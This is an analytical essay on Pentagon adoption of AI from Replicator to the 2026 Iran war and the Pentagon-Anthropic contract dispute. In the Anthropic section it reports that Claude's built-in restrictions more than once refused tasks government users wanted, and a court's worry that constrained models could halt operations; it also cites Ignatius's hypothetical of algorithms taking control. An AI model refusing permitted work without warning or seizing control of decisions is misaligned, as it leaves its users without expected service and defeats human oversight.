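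In *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of Replicator, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman (2026), maintained that the program was on schedule when Hicks left office in January 2025 and said they did not know what happened afterward. They are defending their own work, but they describe the obstacles more precisely than any of Ignatius's columns do.

Some of the resistance they described came from the military services. Air Force leaders had been slow to accept the Predator drone, and the Navy turned a planned carrier-based strike drone into a refueling tanker. The budget process was at least as much of a problem. Planning and approving a new program normally takes two years. If Congress fails to pass a budget on time, a stopgap law largely freezes each budget line at its previous level. The 2024 defense budget arrived six months late, and in 2025 the stopgap lasted all year. Stopgaps protect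 legacy systems even when nobody lobbies for them, because those systems already have budget lines.

Replicator was also much smaller than Brose's proposal. It cost about $1 billion over two years, while Brose wanted almost $40 billion a year for innovation, about 80 times as much per year. But Hicks and Sherman estimate that Congress's July 2025 budget law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of weapons Replicator had bought.

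More money would not have fixed everything. Hvylya's *Pentagon's Replicator program promises thousands of autonomous systems, delivers only hundreds* cites a complaint by David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan in Foreign Affairs that the program bought hardware without working out how groups of autonomous weapons would fight. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* also cites Wall Street Journal sources as saying that the military was struggling to understand how to use some of the systems. Ignatius had treated inertia as a problem of buying the wrong things, but a military can also buy the right things without knowing how to use them.

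### The CDAO and the 2026 strategy

By then the CDAO had its own success, having led a program to connect the data of commanders around the world. The NSCAI had wanted the Pentagon to design this kind of shared network by the end of 2021. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the program had a basic working version within 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later. Radha Plumb used to run the CDAO, so she was partly reviewing her own work.

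In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief. Plumb and Horowitz called this a demotion. They feared that commanders would take it as a sign that AI was still an experiment, and that the office's projects would get stuck in the ordinary budget process.

The Pentagon's adoption of AI does not appear to have slowed in the year that followed. In January 2026 it issued an AI Acceleration Strategy. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law requires them, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. It also told the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. By July GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records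 almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

Palantir's Maven Smart System also spread. In September, Harper (2026) reported that more than 100,000 personnel were using it (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That month the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Pentagon leaders have also ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

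The Pentagon has 1.7 million users of generative AI, so it is hard to describe it as refusing to adopt the technology, even though a user count measures access more than use. Ignatius's diagnosis now fits weapons much better than software. Maven helps choose the F-35's targets and doesn't compete with it for a mission, so the fighter's supporters have no reason to oppose Maven.

### Iran, and the argument over speed

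The 2026 war with Iran was the largest American test of these tools. Central Command, which Kurilla had used as a test bed, used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) described how AI tools also summarized intelligence and helped plan which aircraft and weapons to use in each strike.

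It is harder to say how much of the speed came from AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said under oath that Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, had enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. But Fields (2026), who reported the statement in The Hill, noted that the government was using the statement in court to protect an xAI data center from a pollution lawsuit. The military could have used both models. Either way, the figures measure how fast it chose and struck targets, not how many of the choices were good.

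Brose had asked whether militaries can change without a war. The war in Iran helped bring about change. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, said that "necessity had been the mother of invention" in getting his force to use machine-learning tools it already had, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*.

Some reformers still think the Pentagon is too slow. "We're not keeping up," Robert Work told Semafor in March 2026. He said the Middle East was again distracting the country while China pressed ahead with AI, hypersonic missiles and cyberwarfare. The NSCAI had wanted an AI-ready force by 2025, but in early 2026 Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, was still complaining that the department made too little use of AI. In its new strategy, the Pentagon promised to demonstrate its priority AI projects by July 2026. Kane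 and Chaudhry found in August that it had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

The opposite complaint is that the Pentagon now deploys AI faster than it can test it or decide how to use it. Kane and Chaudhry supported removing old barriers but thought nobody had built enough to replace them. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing staff. A 30-day deadline leaves little time to find out how a model fails. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that officers will defer to a model that writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates, and they argue that haste could eventually slow adoption, because troops bypass tools they don't trust. Their figures for how often models invent facts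 come from an early 2025 benchmark and are a poor guide to current models, but deference becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because people have fewer reasons to check them.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that an officer who picks from a list that software has already sorted is choosing from only part of what the sensors found. They wanted military doctrine to spell out where AI may inform a decision and to keep responsibility for that decision with the commander.

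The Pentagon has been slow to staff its office for the responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website named only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was in charge of the Maven Smart System.

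## Who controls military AI: engineers, companies and the Pentagon

Much of the AI that the Pentagon is now quickly adopting comes from private companies, whose engineers and owners don't always share its goals. Ignatius wrote about the engineers in his January 2019 Washington Post column, *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*, which looked back at the previous year's revolt at Google.

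### The revolt at Google

The contract that caused the trouble was small. Google was to write algorithms for Project Maven for $9 million. According to Ignatius, senior executives wanted a larger share of the government's national security business, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated, but they were secretive with their own employees about the project. The Pentagon said little either. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and Google declined to renew the contract. The employees felt misled. Pentagon officials were enraged that engineers had sunk a project meant to detect terrorist threats, and they got angrier when Google announced plans for a search engine in China. (Google retreated from that too, again after its employees protested.)

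Ignatius thought the secrecy had made things worse, but he attributed Google's withdrawal mainly to opposition from some of its top engineers. A Pentagon official recalled trying to persuade one of them that the Constitution and the Bill of Rights would prevent American excesses. The engineer replied that these safeguards meant little to him because he wasn't a US citizen. More openness might have prevented the petition, but it would not have addressed his objection.

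As a remedy, Ignatius favored writing ethical rules for military AI through public debate. The Defense Innovation Board was already doing this, and it invited the Pentagon's critics and engineers who had never worked with it. At the Harvard meeting, participants debated privacy, how to hold people accountable for what AI does, and how to balance an algorithm's power against how well its results can be explained. The board planned to hold more meetings at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford and then publish draft principles for comment. A senior official told Ignatius that the effort might work because "We've created ways for people who hate us to express their views."

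Ignatius conceded that the engineers "aren't wrong in demanding that the Pentagon set rules" for AI in war. But he called the rupture with Google "potentially disastrous", so he was endorsing their demand more than their refusal to work. Rules can win over engineers who object that there are none, but they are much less likely to persuade someone who doesn't want to help a foreign army, or any army.

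### What the Pentagon adopted

The board sent its recommendations to the Pentagon in October 2019, and Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted five principles in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the Pentagon develops and uses AI.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
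- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

The five principles include two of the Harvard topics, accountability and explanation, in some form, but none is devoted to privacy. The principles do not rule out any type of weapon, so a fully autonomous one could satisfy all five if the Pentagon tested it well and could switch it off.

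In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to require that AI in such weapons be consistent with the principles, which gave them some force inside the department. But the principles are still policy rather than law. A defense secretary can change the directive, and an outsider who thinks the Pentagon has ignored a principle cannot sue on that ground alone. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive testing rules, and without testing the Pentagon has little basis for calling a system "reliable". The office for responsible AI is too short-staffed to make up for that.

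It is hard to tell whether the principles won much trust in Silicon Valley. Ignatius reported that executives at Microsoft and Amazon had resisted their employees' protests before the board published any principles, so their continued cooperation with the Pentagon is weak evidence of such trust.

### Owners who could walk away

In the war in Ukraine, Ignatius saw companies helping eagerly, and he began to worry about what would happen if their owners changed their minds. In the second half of his December 2022 report, Ignatius wrote that the algorithms Ukraine used to find Russian soldiers "aren't all that different" from the facial recognition that helps China repress its citizens. He thought the West was lucky, "in a sense", that private companies had developed most of this technology. Then he asked what would happen in three cases:

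1. An entrepreneur decides to wage a private war.
2. Authoritarian movements gain control of democratic societies and use the technology to control people.
3. Algorithms take control themselves, for reasons they can't explain and at speeds people can't match.

His example of private power was Elon Musk. If Musk thought SpaceX wasn't being paid enough, or that Ukraine ought to compromise, he could cut off Ukraine's satellite link, as he had briefly threatened to do that fall. This differs from the danger in Ignatius's question, because Musk would be abandoning a war rather than starting one. It is also more plausible, since an owner can end a service with one decision, while fighting a private war requires weapons and people willing to use them.

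Ignatius returned to Musk in his May 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network. He said private companies had made launches so cheap that putting 5,000 satellites in orbit was now fairly trivial, whereas the United States had once relied on Russia to launch some of its satellites. He then imagined Musk waking up one morning tired of "forever wars", remembering that he wanted to sell Teslas in China, and cutting off Starlink in Ukraine. Ignatius mentioned a check to prevent this, but still found the example "all too realistic". He didn't say what the check was, but he may have meant a contract, because the Pentagon had been buying Starlink service for Ukraine since 2023. He joked that his host would help figure out a solution.

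The warning about algorithms gets less attention than the one about Musk. Ignatius expected human judgment to become more important as machines grew more powerful, but he didn't explain how a person could exercise it over decisions made too fast to follow. The principle of traceability might help when it is unclear how a machine reached a decision, but it can't give an officer more time to review the explanation.

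### Refusal, contract and law

An engineer can refuse to work on military AI, a company can write limits into its contracts, and Congress can pass a law that binds the Pentagon and every supplier. Ignatius did not distinguish between these forms of control, and his arguments support some better than others.

Ignatius's concession to Google's engineers supports refusing work as a way to get the Pentagon to write rules, but it doesn't support giving engineers a veto. They never really had one, since Maven continued without Google. In 2025 Google even dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A veto also faces a fair democratic objection, since the engineer who told the Pentagon official that he wasn't a citizen was helping to decide what the US military could buy.

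The Starlink example is an argument against letting an owner withdraw a vital service at will during a war. It is a much weaker argument against limits that both sides agree on beforehand, because a commander who knows what a product won't do can plan around it or buy something else. Ignatius's fear of authoritarians could even support contractual limits, since a company that refuses to help is one of the few obstacles left if the government itself becomes authoritarian. Ignatius did not draw that conclusion. He wrote that private enterprise gave the West an advantage so long as companies and their chief executives shared the democratic values of Western governments, but that condition offers no protection if the governments lose those values.

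Ignatius's argument for "a broader public debate" best supports regulation by statute, because legislators answer to voters and a statute would apply to whichever company won the contract. But he never proposed one. In 2019 he was content for the Pentagon to write its own rules after listening to its critics.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a good test of these arguments, which Ignatius made before it began and which do not commit him to either side. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court's account summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to put "any lawful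 use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, label the company a supply chain risk, or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. Hegseth then made it the first American company to receive the supply chain risk label, which was meant for foreign adversaries.

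The Pentagon's supporters argued mainly about who should decide. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* pointed out that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public, while the department answers to an elected president. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) argued that the federal government, including Congress, should dictate the terms of war, and that no company should. The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Its official Emil Michael described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how much they relied on Anthropic and saw the risk of losing access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). This is very close to Ignatius's worry about Starlink. It also makes Hegseth's threats look less contradictory, since the Pentagon could consider a product too useful to lose and still see a risk in depending on it.

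In a letter quoted in QOSHE's *The Pentagon at War with Anthropic* (2026), Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He wanted exceptions only for a narrow set of uses that he thought could undermine democratic values. Anthropic also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The phrase "any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon less on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. The Contrarian's *Trump and Hegseth Want AI Without Rules* argued that no law restricts the development of autonomous weapons. The laws of war still govern how a military uses them. The Constitution and federal statutes already limit surveillance.

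Besides the limits in its contract, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. According to the appeals court opinion described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users wanted. The opinion also mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. This is in tension with Amodei's assurance, and it weakens the comparison with a limit that a commander can plan around. If officers discover a restriction only when the software refuses a task, they face a small version of the Starlink problem.

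A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally go elsewhere. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) described the underlying disagreement as ordinary market bargaining, which the government then took much further. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, made much the same distinction in August. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down one of two designations, along with Donald Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

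On September 25, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which was made under a different law. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably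 grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. It has had more difficulty dropping the company entirely. In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month the contractors learned that they could disregard this instruction for now. The National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Mythos model, which its senior officials wanted for finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026)).

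Ignatius's warning about dependence gives the Pentagon a good reason to want several suppliers, which it now has. But once it can replace a company that refuses, it has much less need to punish that company. His fears about authoritarian governments and unexplained machine decisions support the content of Anthropic's limits, but not the idea that a company should set them. Anthropic's refusal also had the same weakness as the revolt at Google, because the Pentagon could take most of the work elsewhere.

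A statute on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would bind the replacements too, and it would answer the objection that nobody elected Amodei. Much less would then depend on the phrase "any lawful use". But Congress would have to write the statute, and Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, found Congress "largely absent" from the dispute.
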